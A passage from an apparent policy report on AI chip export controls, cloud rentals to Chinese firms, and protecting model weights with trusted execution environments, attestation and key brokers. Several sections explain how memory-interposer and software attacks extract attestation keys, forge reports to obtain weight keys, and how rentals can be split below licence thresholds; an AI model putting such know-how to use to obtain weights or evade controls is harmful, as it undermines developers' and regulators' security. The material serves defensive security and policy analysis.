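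It is too early to judge the results of the November rule, because data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be contested, so prosecutors may find it hard to punish those rentals.

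### US chips that run Chinese models

American chips also help Chinese developers when no Chinese company rents them. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, a commentary by Bresnick and two CSET colleagues (2026), reports that at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer the latest model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. These services spread Chinese models around the world and can earn money for their developers.

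This is a commercial and diplomatic problem for the United States more than a failure of its location rules. The chips are where the rules allow them, the provider may be American, and the weights are public. Running a finished model for customers also does not give its developer a cluster to train the next one. An official who wants to limit China's ability to train models should count these services separately from rentals to Chinese laboratories.

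### The Remote Access Security Act

The main US export control law, passed in 2018, does not explicitly cover remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The Remote Access Security Act would extend the law to a foreign person's use of a US-controlled item through a network connection, including the internet, according to Congress Docket's summary, *Remote Access Security Act*.

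The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee. It had made no further progress by June, and no Senate vote has been publicly reported since.

The bill could still matter even though BIS now has its own rule. Morrison Foerster describes the BIS rule as applying when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it abroad. The rule would apparently not cover a chip that stays in Texas, even if a company in Beijing rents it. Tang and Tran consider rules for foreign data centres fairly practical, because BIS can attach conditions to the export. They think the bill could provide clearer authority over data centres in the United States.

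Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports could produce leads about dishonest customers, but a dishonest provider would not report itself.

### Checking who the cloud customer is

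Governments increasingly want sellers of computing power to identify their customers, as banks must. For AI chips, the useful facts are where the customer is headquartered, which company ultimately owns it, who will log in, and how much computing power it is renting.

The United States already requires some of this for chips it allows into China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began considering licences for Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than the company's best chips, under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Tang and Tran explain that applicants must disclose prospective remote users and prevent unauthorised remote access. They doubt that US officials can audit this inside China, where companies can move chips after import and hide the real user behind a shell company.

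Customers can also divide a large job among many small rentals. A company that rented 750 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres would have 7,500 chips while staying below the November rule's threshold of roughly 760 at each one. Slow links between the sites would make it hard to train one large model this way, but the company could easily run separate experiments or serve its own customers.

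Some experts Tang and Tran consulted said the threshold might need to be ten times lower if a job could be split ten ways. For the November rule, that would be about 76 chips, or roughly ten standard servers, which a university or small company might rent for ordinary work. Providers would also have to monitor customers, most of them lawful, for accounts that share payment details, log in at similar times or coordinate their jobs.

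Stricter checks could also push buyers back towards smuggling. Tang and Tran expect that if renting becomes harder, some companies will try to get the hardware instead, and others may move to providers outside US control. A government that tightens its cloud rules should therefore watch for more diversion of physical chips and not treat a fall in rentals as proof that Chinese companies have less computing power.

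### What a perfect location check would have caught

If every exported chip had reported its true position at all times, which PLV cannot achieve, officials would have learned a lot about smuggling but very little about rentals.

| Case | What the check would have shown | What officials would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | How many of the roughly 80,000 chips were in China | Who was using them |
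| Megaspeed | Where the missing 50,000 chips were | Who rented the other 86,000, and who ultimately owned the company |
| Chinese university purchases | Restricted chips at Chinese institutions | What the chips were for |
| Engineers in Malaysia | Chips in their approved location | That a Chinese company was training models on them |
| Licensed H200s in China | Chips in a permitted country | Whether the buyer was letting a banned organisation use them |
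| DeepSeek's model on US cloud services | Chips in their approved location | Which model they were running |

Nearly two-thirds of Megaspeed's chips seem to have been at its own sites, and all of those would have passed a perfect location check. But its anchor customer was Alibaba, and its suppliers may have needed licences that they never obtained.

A built-in requirement that the owner regularly renew a permission to keep the chip working could do more about smuggling, because a smuggler could not avoid the check by taking the chip offline. This would require little surveillance, since the issuer would need to know only the chip's identity and its registered owner. The main drawback is the power it would give the issuer over honest customers, which is the objection to kill switches in the debate over the Chip Security Act. The requirement would also do nothing about rentals, because the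 owner of a rented chip could renew the permission as usual.

Cloud providers could close much of the rental gap by controlling account permissions. A provider would confirm the customer's ultimate owner before a large rental and cut off access if the ownership information turned out to be false. At a threshold of several hundred chips, this affects few customers and mostly uses information the provider already needs for a contract that large. It would not work if the provider were hiding something, so an outside auditor would have to compare the customer list with the ownership records, payments and chip hours.

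Stopping cloud companies from running DeepSeek's public model would require much more intrusive checks. The customers could be hospitals or software firms with no connection to China, so checking their identities would not help. The provider would have to monitor which model each customer was running, including on machines rented for private work. Even then, anyone could download the weights and run them elsewhere.

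## Locking weights to approved hardware

Locking a model to approved machines requires the encryption, the TEE, attestation and the key broker to work together in a fixed order, because each step prevents a different attack.

### Who takes part

Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a detailed design for this in 2025. It gives principles for building such a system and does not describe how Anthropic serves its own models. The design has three parties who do not trust one another. The model owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret. The data owner, usually a customer, wants to keep its questions and the model's answers secret. The service provider supplies the machines and wants to show the other two that it cannot read their secrets. The provider can be a cloud company or the customer's own data centre.

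The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the host's operating system, network and storage. The attacker could be a hacker who broke in or the provider itself.

A program called a loader decrypts the weights and runs the model inside the TEE. The loader is not secret, and the host could take it apart, so it must not contain the decryption key or any other secret. The key has to come from outside after the loader has started.

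### One launch in order

Before sending the weights anywhere, the developer encrypts them with a data key. It then has the data key encrypted with a second key that never leaves the broker. With this method, called envelope encryption, the broker only has to handle a short key rather than a file of a terabyte or more.

The launch begins with the encrypted weights on the host's storage. A thief who copies them can't use them without the key. If someone alters the file, an encryption method such as AES-GCM detects the change and decryption fails. The encrypted file should still have some protection, because a thief can keep it for years and hope to get the key later.

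The host starts the loader inside a TEE, and the loader asks the broker for a challenge (a random number), as in PLV. The broker refuses any request whose number is wrong, expired or already used, so an attacker cannot reuse the evidence from an earlier launch.

As the machine starts up, it computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of each layer of software from the firmware to the loader. The processor signs a report containing these measurements, the challenge, and a new public key that the loader created for this launch. The AI chip signs a report about itself with its own private key. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, this key is fused into each Blackwell chip at the factory and never exposed to software. A host cannot hide a change to the loader, because the change would alter the measurement and editing the report would invalidate the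 signature.

To check this evidence, the broker traces the certificates behind each signature back to the manufacturer, which exposes software imitating a chip. It also checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of those certificates, for example because a key leaked, and compares the measurements with the approved list. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists the reasons for refusal in Nvidia's version of the process: stale evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked credentials, or an AI chip in an unapproved state. Any one of these is enough to keep the weights encrypted.

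If everything matches, the broker encrypts the data key with the public key from the report and sends it back. Only the loader that created the public key has the private key needed to decrypt the data key. This defeats a relay attack, in which an attacker's computer forwards the challenge to a genuine machine and presents that machine's evidence as its own. The broker would approve the evidence, but the attacker would receive an encrypted key that only the genuine machine can decrypt. If the attacker puts a different public key in the report, the signature check fails and the broker sends nothing.

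Finally, the loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE. In one version, the AI chip receives the key directly and the main processor only passes along encrypted data. In another, the processor decrypts the weights in its own TEE and encrypts them again for the chip. Both versions stop the host from reading the weights on their way to the chip. If the chip cannot set up a protected connection, the loader should stop, because falling back to an unprotected chip would undo the protection from the earlier steps. For chips without their own TEE, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to reserve the chip for the processor's TEE. They warn that this is not fully secure, since data travels unencrypted between the processor and the chip.

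A routine firmware update can also make a legitimate machine fail these checks. The update changes the measurements, so the model will not start again until someone approves the new ones. The developer also has to remove old versions from the approved list. If an old loader with a known flaw is still approved, an attacker can install it, pass every check, and use the flaw to reach the weights.

### Agreeing on the software inside the TEE

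A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. If the approved loader has a function that exports the weights, the hardware will still attest to the loader and the broker will release the key.

The developer and the provider therefore both need to inspect the loader's source code, and customers may want to as well. They also need to know that the program on the machine came from that code. If the developer compiles it, the customer can't be sure the developer hasn't added a way to read its data. If the provider compiles it, the developer has the same worry about the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and gets an identical file.

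Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* is less strict. It suggests that the parties can usually agree on signed files, permitted network connections, logging rules and a key-release policy without reading all of each other's code, but accepts that high-security deployments may need a source review or an outside audit. Frontier weights justify the stricter approach. One well-designed loader can serve many models and may rarely need to change, which makes the review more practical.

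Even so, reviewers cannot check everything in the TEE, which may also contain an operating system and large AI libraries such as PyTorch. A flaw in any of them could expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing every component the loader does not need.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for this process called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). It is meant for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure, such as a cloud that must stay within one country. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that "WCM protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

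The manifest is a file that identifies a particular set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them. It lists the measurements of approved software and the evidence that the hardware must supply. Both the model's builder and the custodian, the organisation that runs the key broker, sign it. Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the broker must also be told in advance which manifest to trust. Otherwise an attacker could write a manifest that approves a modified loader, sign it with their own keys, and present it to the broker with valid signatures.

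Siddique demonstrated the broker's decision with two requests. The broker released a key for the request with the approved software measurement and refused the other because its measurement was not on the accepted list. Both requests used simulated evidence and a placeholder key, with no model involved. Anyone can repeat the demonstration on an ordinary computer, since the broker and the protected workload run in the same Python process.

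OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an Nvidia H100, and separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence than the demonstration, but it is the company's own account, and one H100 is far smaller than the systems that serve frontier models. OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. That makes hidden changes during compilation less likely, but it doesn't show the code is free of flaws.

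The standard comes with a public suite of 91 checks in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. The checks cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, the handling of the key while a model runs, and the records of models derived from the original. Passing all 91 shows that the reference software gives the expected answers to those test cases. This is useful because a broker that mishandles an expired challenge or an unknown measurement would be unsafe on any hardware.

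Passing the suite doesn't show that a real TEE keeps the weights secret. The checks use invented certificates instead of the manufacturers' real ones, and they skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips. The Agentic AI Foundation article calls the suite a self-test, not an independent certification. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature could also come from an attacker who had extracted the chip's key.

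A licensing official who sees "91 of 91 passed" in an application should therefore ask for tests on the type of machine the operator will use. The operator should show that a correct launch succeeds and that the broker refuses when a tester changes the loader, replays an old challenge, substitutes another public key or turns off a chip's protected mode.

### Where the key broker runs

Anyone who can change the broker's policy can read the weights without breaking into a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy of Amazon's key service to approve their own access, and decrypts the model.

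A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient place for the broker, because it may already be able to check attestations from that company's TEEs. But the company then holds the machines, the encrypted weights and the keys. Running the broker on the developer's own machines avoids this, although it requires the developer to build a secure key service, check attestations correctly, and protect the connection between the broker and the host.

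The broker can also run inside a TEE alongside the model, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. RAND requires the TEE to generate and store the encryption key at SL4 and SL5, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret as effectively requiring this option. For a model hosted abroad, this puts the key in the host's building, where the developer may find it harder to withdraw. Some TEEs also have no permanent storage, so the key would exist only in memory and would be lost if the machine switched off.

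A model provider can control the broker's policy without controlling the broker itself. In Nvidia's *Reference Implementations*, the model provider controls the policy for the model's keys, while the customer controls the infrastructure. The key-management software, made by Fortanix, is available as an online service or can be installed on the customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone except the model owner controls the broker and only software enforces its policy, that party could technically decrypt the weights. An assessor should therefore ask where the broker runs and who administers it, as well as who writes the policy.

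For the riskiest models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the broker offline and connecting it only when an approved machine needs to decrypt the weights. They also recommend logging every decryption. Keeping the broker offline and requiring two people to approve each launch would together slow recovery if a data centre failed at night.

### Who should hold the keys

The table compares four key holders. It assumes that attestation works properly and that the host has no other way to get the weights.

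| Key holder | Who could force a release | What happens if the broker goes offline |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its home state, and any state where it has staff or assets that matter to it | The host cannot start new copies, even if its own machines work |
| Cloud operator | Any state with power over the operator, which usually includes the host state | The host cannot start new copies; the same fault may also stop the machines |
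| Host state | Nobody needs to, because the state can approve any machine it likes | The state can repair the broker itself, and the developer cannot prevent launches |
| Several holders who must agree | A state or group that can pressure enough of them | Launches continue if enough of the other holders can respond |

Developer custody gives the best protection against a host state, provided that the people who run the broker live and work elsewhere. But it also lets the developer or its home government cut the host off, and a country that runs its hospitals or ministries on the model has good reason to object to that. Host custody removes this risk but gives the developer no protection against the host.

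One compromise is to split the key cryptographically into three shares, so that any two can rebuild it but one alone reveals nothing about it. Suppose each holder has an independent 5% chance of giving in to pressure. The chance that at least two do is 3 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.7%. The key also remains usable when one holder is offline. If each holder is independently online 99% of the time, at least two are available about 99.97% of the time. Requiring all three would reduce that to about 97%.

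These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent. Three companies in one country could all receive the same court order, and three brokers running the same software could share a flaw. The holders should therefore be under different governments and have different administrators. Each should also check the attestation independently and seal its share to the loader, because a central computer that collected the shares would hold the whole key.

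WCM requires two signatures on its manifest, which determine the policy the broker should follow. Requiring two signatures does not split the key, so a dishonest custodian who holds the complete key could still ignore the policy.

Ansari reviewed proposals for several governments to jointly approve large training runs and found no prototype. One unsolved problem is what to do when a signatory does not respond. A developer that splits a key among several holders also has to plan for one of them not responding, for example by naming a reserve holder.

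Holding the key also gives no control over the machines' power supply. Nvidia says confidential computing does not guarantee availability, so a host that cannot read the weights can still switch off the model.

### What withdrawing a key can and cannot do

To withdraw access, the developer tells the broker to refuse future requests. The next launch then fails, but a model that is already running can normally continue, because attestation usually happens only once, at startup. Likewise, if the broker has an outage, the site keeps serving customers at first, then gradually loses capacity as machines crash or need to restart.

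WCM goes further by making permission to run expire. The loader must renew its authorisation at set intervals or stop serving the model and wipe its key. If the developer sets a 24-hour interval, a model could run for up to a day after the developer withdraws permission, and a broker outage of more than a day would stop every copy. A ten-minute interval makes withdrawal much faster, but a short network fault could then shut down the whole service.

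Renewal also depends on the loader behaving as intended. The loader needs a clock that the host cannot slow down, or the host could stretch an hour's permission into a week. Besides wiping the key, the loader has to erase any decrypted weights from memory, because they can be used without the key. Siddique cautions that a status change in the Python software does not prove that the machine has cleared its memory.

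Withdrawal has no effect on a readable copy that has already left the TEE, because a thief can run it with software that never contacts the broker. It also has no effect if the thief has both the data key and the encrypted file. The developer can encrypt the model again with a new key, but the old key still opens the old file.

Withdrawing keys is most useful before anyone has copied the weights, such as when a contract ends, a data centre changes owners or researchers announce a flaw in the hardware. After a suspected theft, the developer should still withdraw the keys to prevent further copying, but should assume that the thief has a working model.

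### How many chips one protected system can cover

The largest models need many chips, so protecting a single chip is not enough. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support several chips working together. The claim came from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues, who also wrote that Nvidia had suggested it would introduce multi-chip support in its next generation.

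Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 servers can protect up to eight AI chips as a group and encrypt the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between them. All the chips in a server have to be in confidential mode, and a customer who needs more than one has to take them all. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* also rules out dividing a chip among several users. These restrictions make little difference to a company serving a frontier model, which would use the whole server anyway, but they are more expensive for a hospital that needs only three chips.

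Eight chips may still be too few. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, less than half the size of Kimi K3. Newer chips have more memory, so eight of them can hold a larger model, but developers also spread models over more chips to serve more people at once.

Nvidia's latest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 AI chips and 36 processors in one rack. Nvidia says the system's confidential computing covers the whole rack. VentureBeat describes it as the first rack-scale system to cover processors, AI chips and the NVLink connections together. The rack has more than three times as many AI chips as the 20 H100s needed to hold Kimi K3, and each chip is newer and larger than an H100.

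In October, Patrizio (2026) reported in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that the cloud company CoreWeave was already offering the NVL72. A provider with the right hardware may not offer its confidential mode, so the customer's contract should require it. The broker should also check evidence from every chip, processor and switch that can read the weights.

### How much slower protected chips are

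Nvidia measured how much confidential computing slows down a model. It served Qwen3.5, an openly available model, on B300 chips with the protection off and then on. Qwen3.5 has 397 billion weights, about a seventh as many as Kimi K3. The table gives the loss in throughput, which is the amount of text each chip produced per second. Nvidia counts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every answer was 1,024 tokens long.

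| Requests handled at once | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average performance loss across the 14 tests was about 4%. The loss was 2% or less in only two of the tests, although Nvidia advertises performance of "up to 98%" of an unprotected system. In the worst case, an operator would need about 8% more chips to do the same work. That is a real expense for a large data centre, but small compared with the cost of training a model that a thief could copy.

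Most of the slowdown comes from two sources. Sending each piece of work securely to the chip takes extra time, which matters more when the pieces are small. Encryption also slows data transfer between the main processor and the chip. Nvidia reduced both effects by changing the software that serves the model, so an operator using older software could see a larger slowdown.

The tests also favour Nvidia because the model ran inside a virtual machine both with and without protection, so the results leave out any slowdown from moving to a virtual machine. Nvidia lists the delay before the first word of an answer among its measurements, but its results table omits it. An operator whose customers care about quick replies would need to measure that delay on its own system.

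### Using the same protection for training

Large training runs are much harder to protect this way. A cluster of 100,000 chips would fill almost 1,400 racks of 72 chips each. Protection inside each rack does not cover the network between racks, which can carry both the weights and updates to them. The developer would have to encrypt that traffic separately, and every rack would have to pass attestation before joining the run.

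Nvidia's results for serving models are a poor guide to how much this would slow training. Its tests used a small group of chips answering separate requests, while chips in a training run repeatedly exchange large amounts of data. A developer would need to measure the slowdown across many racks, because a test on eight chips would miss most of that traffic.

Frequent software changes are another difficulty. A loader can stay the same for months, but researchers change training code constantly, and each change produces a new measurement that someone has to review and approve. If approval becomes automatic, an insider could add a few lines that copy the weights out, and the broker would still release the key.

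Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention protected training as one way to keep the weights secret from the start, even from the developer's own staff, but their paper doesn't cover how to design it. Their simpler alternative is to secure the training machines as well as possible, encrypt the finished model, and then destroy the unencrypted weights. Until a developer has tested protected training at full scale, it should train at a site it controls and use attested key release for the copies it sends elsewhere.

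## Testing whether the locks hold when someone else owns the building

A key broker releases a model's key when a chip signs the right statement. That signature is good evidence only while the chip's signing key stays secret, and the host can open the machine at any time. In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that tested this assumption. All three used cheap equipment, and two extracted the keys that attestation depends on.

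### Three attacks on server memory

The attacks target the connection between a server's main processor and its memory. The memory sits on removable modules, so anyone who opens the case can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot. The processor encrypts protected data before writing it to memory, which is supposed to make the traffic useless to an eavesdropper.

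Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer costing less than €50 to interfere with the signals between processor and memory and reach protected data on both Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and has no easy fix, because the weakness is in the hardware. In 2024 the same team published BadRAM, an attack using equipment that cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, which Battering RAM bypasses.

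WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads the traffic. It works against SGX, the older of Intel's two TEEs, and the equipment costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers extracted a secret attestation key from a machine they described as "in fully trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extends WireTap to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which broke both SGX and TDX, Intel's newer TEE for whole virtual machines. On AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program running inside SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia, AMD, and Intel*, calls it a three-minute attack and reports that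 one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which most burglars would lack but the host already has.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
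| Access needed | The server's motherboard | The inside of the server | The inside of the server and control of its operating system |
| What it exposed | Data in protected memory | An Intel attestation key | Intel attestation keys, and secrets of programs inside Intel and AMD TEEs |
| Can the attacker forge attestation? | Plausibly on Intel, whose signing keys pass through the same kind of memory | Yes | Yes, for Intel |
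| Nvidia attestation | Not a target | Not a target | The researchers passed it with another computer's report |
| Makers' answer | Outside the threat model | Outside the threat model | Outside the threat model; AMD plans no fix |

Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. A state could have afforded that, so the lower price changes little for a developer mainly worried about the host government. It matters more for threats such as a bribed technician or a criminal group. RAND's weakest class of attacker could now afford the parts but would still lack the skill.

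### Why the encryption gives way

Server TEEs use deterministic encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext, as long as the key stays the same. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the ciphertext directly but can notice when a value repeats. With enough known values to compare against, they can work out some of the secret ones.

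Intel's first version of SGX, made for personal computers, avoided this by changing the encryption with every write. It could protect only a few hundred megabytes, while servers need up to a terabyte or more, and the stronger method is slow at that scale. Intel indicated to the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026. An official approving a site today should therefore assume that the servers will be vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

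Software can make the attack harder. TEE.fail suggests mixing a changing counter into sensitive data before the processor encrypts it, so that the ciphertext stops repeating. The developer would have to rearrange the program's memory, which might be practical for the tiny data key but much harder for a terabyte of weights and all the software that handles them.

### How the attack reaches Nvidia's chips

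None of the three attacks reads weights out of an AI chip's own memory, which is in the same package as the processor and has no slot for an interposer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also encrypt their links to the main processor and to each other (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). However, a broker that checks such a system relies on signed reports from both the main processor and the AI chip.

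An attacker with an extracted Intel key can forge Intel's attestation report. Chuang and colleagues found that they could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Goodin explains that this worked because Nvidia's report does not identify the virtual machine using the chip. The researchers then passed Nvidia's checks while running two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, without the protection of a trusted execution environment (TEE).

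Nvidia responded that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk of this kind of attack. Nvidia could also tie each report to one virtual machine, which would prevent an attacker from using a report from another machine. But that would probably not stop a host that owns Nvidia chips. The host could forge the Intel report for a virtual machine it controls, attach a genuine AI chip, and read whatever the broker sends.

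### What a forged signature unlocks

An attacker with an extracted attestation key can sign a false report that contains the approved software measurement, the broker's latest challenge and the attacker's own public key. The signature is valid, so the broker can't distinguish this report from a real one and encrypts the data key with the attacker's public key instead of the approved loader's. *πCreds* (2026) concludes that extracting the key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

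The extracted key doesn't have to come from the machine meant to run the model. If the broker accepts any up-to-date Intel server, an attacker can buy one, extract its key in private, and use it to request the weights of a model hosted in a guarded building on another continent. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted file, which a host already has and an outside thief might find in a backup.

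An attacker may be able to steal keys without forging a report. When Chuang and colleagues tested the software of Secret Network, a blockchain service, they read its private key from protected memory and used it to get the master key for the whole network. With an AI model, an attacker could similarly steal the data key, or the weights themselves if the main processor decrypts them before passing them on. Sending the data key directly to the AI chip exposes less, which is a good reason to prefer that design.

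In these demonstrations, the researchers attacked their own copies of blockchain services and a tool for running protected applications, not a frontier model. Some blockchain networks are unusually exposed because anyone with a suitable machine can join. An AI developer can choose its hosts, which makes an attack by a stranger much less likely, but choosing them does not help if a host later turns hostile or its government takes over the site.

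### Attacks that don't need a screwdriver

Guards cannot stop a software attack. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack runs unauthorised code on the chip's built-in security processor and extracts a root secret. AMD derives the keys that sign the chip's attestation reports from this secret, so an attacker who has it could sign a report that lists newer firmware than the machine has. A broker that only checks for up-to-date firmware might therefore accept a compromised chip.

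Milan is an older generation of processor, and a broker can refuse it. The attack still shows the risk of relying on one processor model for a whole site, because the developer might have to stop using that model overnight.

An attack that once required physical access can become possible remotely. The University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026) describes an attack that makes a computer treat two memory addresses as the same place. Earlier researchers had to open the machine to do this, but the new version needs only a script. It affects consumer Windows computers with poorly protected memory modules, and Microsoft has issued fixes, so it is not evidence of a flaw in server TEEs. But it shows why a developer should keep checking new research even if its site is well guarded.

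### Why the makers call physical attacks out of scope

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that interposer attacks are outside the scope of its TEEs' protection. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it does not plan to provide mitigations. Intel told Goodin that fully protecting memory would add significantly to the cost of owning a server, and AMD pointed to the other layers of security in a modern data centre.

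This is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company but worries about hackers, other customers or a careless administrator. Few of these people can open a server, and the company employs guards and has a reputation to protect. Stronger memory encryption would mainly protect the few customers who distrust their provider, so making every buyer pay for it could be a poor bargain.

The answer is weak for a developer whose main threat is the host, because physical access is the host's greatest advantage. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin that protection against physical access is "the entire point" of these products. Even a reputable provider could become a threat if its government ordered it to attack its own machines, though Goodin says it is unclear whether governments could compel this.

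Marketing has obscured the limits. Goodin found that Nvidia had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that Anthropic had said a TEE includes protections against physical attacks. Technical papers can also mislead readers who skip the assumptions. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes Intel's TDX as detecting attempts to replay or remap memory, whereas Chuang and colleagues say that TEEs lost replay protection when they moved from personal computers to servers.

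Tools built on TEEs have the same gap. *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about generative AI models, trusts the H100 hardware and excludes memory interposers and physically swapped chips from its threat model. Before relying on a proof from such a system, an official should check whether its threat model counts the host as an attacker.

### Tying attestation to a guarded building

The most useful remedy available now is for the developer to record the identity of each processor when engineers install it at a guarded site, and have the broker refuse all others, even genuine ones. A thief then gains nothing by extracting a key from a second-hand server of the same type. If the model runs on 200 servers, the thief has to reach one of those 200.

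Several groups are developing this idea. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying the attestation of a protected virtual machine to a particular data centre. Secret Network responded to WireTap by limiting its network to known machines and suspending new applications. Chuang and colleagues say that other blockchain services are also adopting location checks or lists of approved processors.

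The basic list is simple enough to use today, but if the host compiles it, the developer is trusting the host again. The developer's staff or an independent inspector should be present when the servers arrive to record the processors and seal the cases. PLV can't replace this inspection, because it relies on a protected key in the chip and is too coarse to identify a building.

An approved list also does not protect the machines on it, so the host still has to be kept out of them. Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp has additional protections that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD TEE.

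### Revocation and inspections

Revoking a compromised chip's certificate works well if a stolen key appears in public or a researcher reports it, but badly against an intelligence agency, which would use the key secretly. The manufacturer could revoke a whole generation of processors, but that would also shut out every honest customer who uses them.

Inspections are also possible now, but sampling works less well for detecting tampering than for counting chips, because a host that wants a key needs to tamper with only one server. An inspector who opens 30 of 1,000 servers at random has a 3% chance of picking that one.

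Occasional inspections could also miss an attack. Goodin reports that an attacker does not need to reconnect the equipment after a successful attack, so the host could remove it before the next visit. Continuous monitoring is therefore more useful. Cameras and seals that the host cannot control would help, as would treating an unexplained shutdown as a possible break-in, since fitting an interposer normally requires switching the server off.

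Guards need to respond to alarms quickly. The SL5 draft follows US intelligence standards, which require a response within 5 or 15 minutes depending on how staff store the material, and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would also have accepted 15 minutes. Either could be too slow to stop a three-minute attack. The SL5 draft partly addresses this by adding fences, access controls on the building and other outer layers, so that guards can detect intruders well before they reach the server room. These layers work against outsiders, but the developer also needs guards who would refuse entry to the host's staff.

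### What SL5 requires from the hardware

The SL5 draft asks for chips that protect a model even after an attacker takes over the host computer or physically attacks the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell falls short because, according to Thiergart and colleagues, its memory isolation and code checks both depend on the main processor's trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE.fail attack breaks that kind of TEE, so the AI chip's protection can fail even if the chip itself has no flaw.

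Under SL5, the AI chip would control the host's access to the chip's memory. It would block that access before decrypting any data and encrypt the results before restoring access. It would also verify the identity of other AI chips directly rather than through the host. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, shows one way to remove the main processor from the set of trusted components, but it is not available as a product.

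The draft also describes a subtler attack, in which a hostile host could combine several approved operations, each harmless by itself, into a sequence that leaks the weights. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, or run only a small set of larger programs that reviewers have checked for leaks. The second option doesn't need the manufacturer's help but makes more work for the laboratory. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either would be practical for training and research.

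Before the chips enter service, a laboratory would test a sample to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. It would also examine critical hardware with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards. Racks that process the most sensitive models would need shielding that cuts radio emissions by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion, because states can extract information from them.

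The draft lets a site's own security chief certify the building, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives meaningful assurance. For a site abroad, a licensing official should ask for an outside assessor.

### Enclosures that detect tampering

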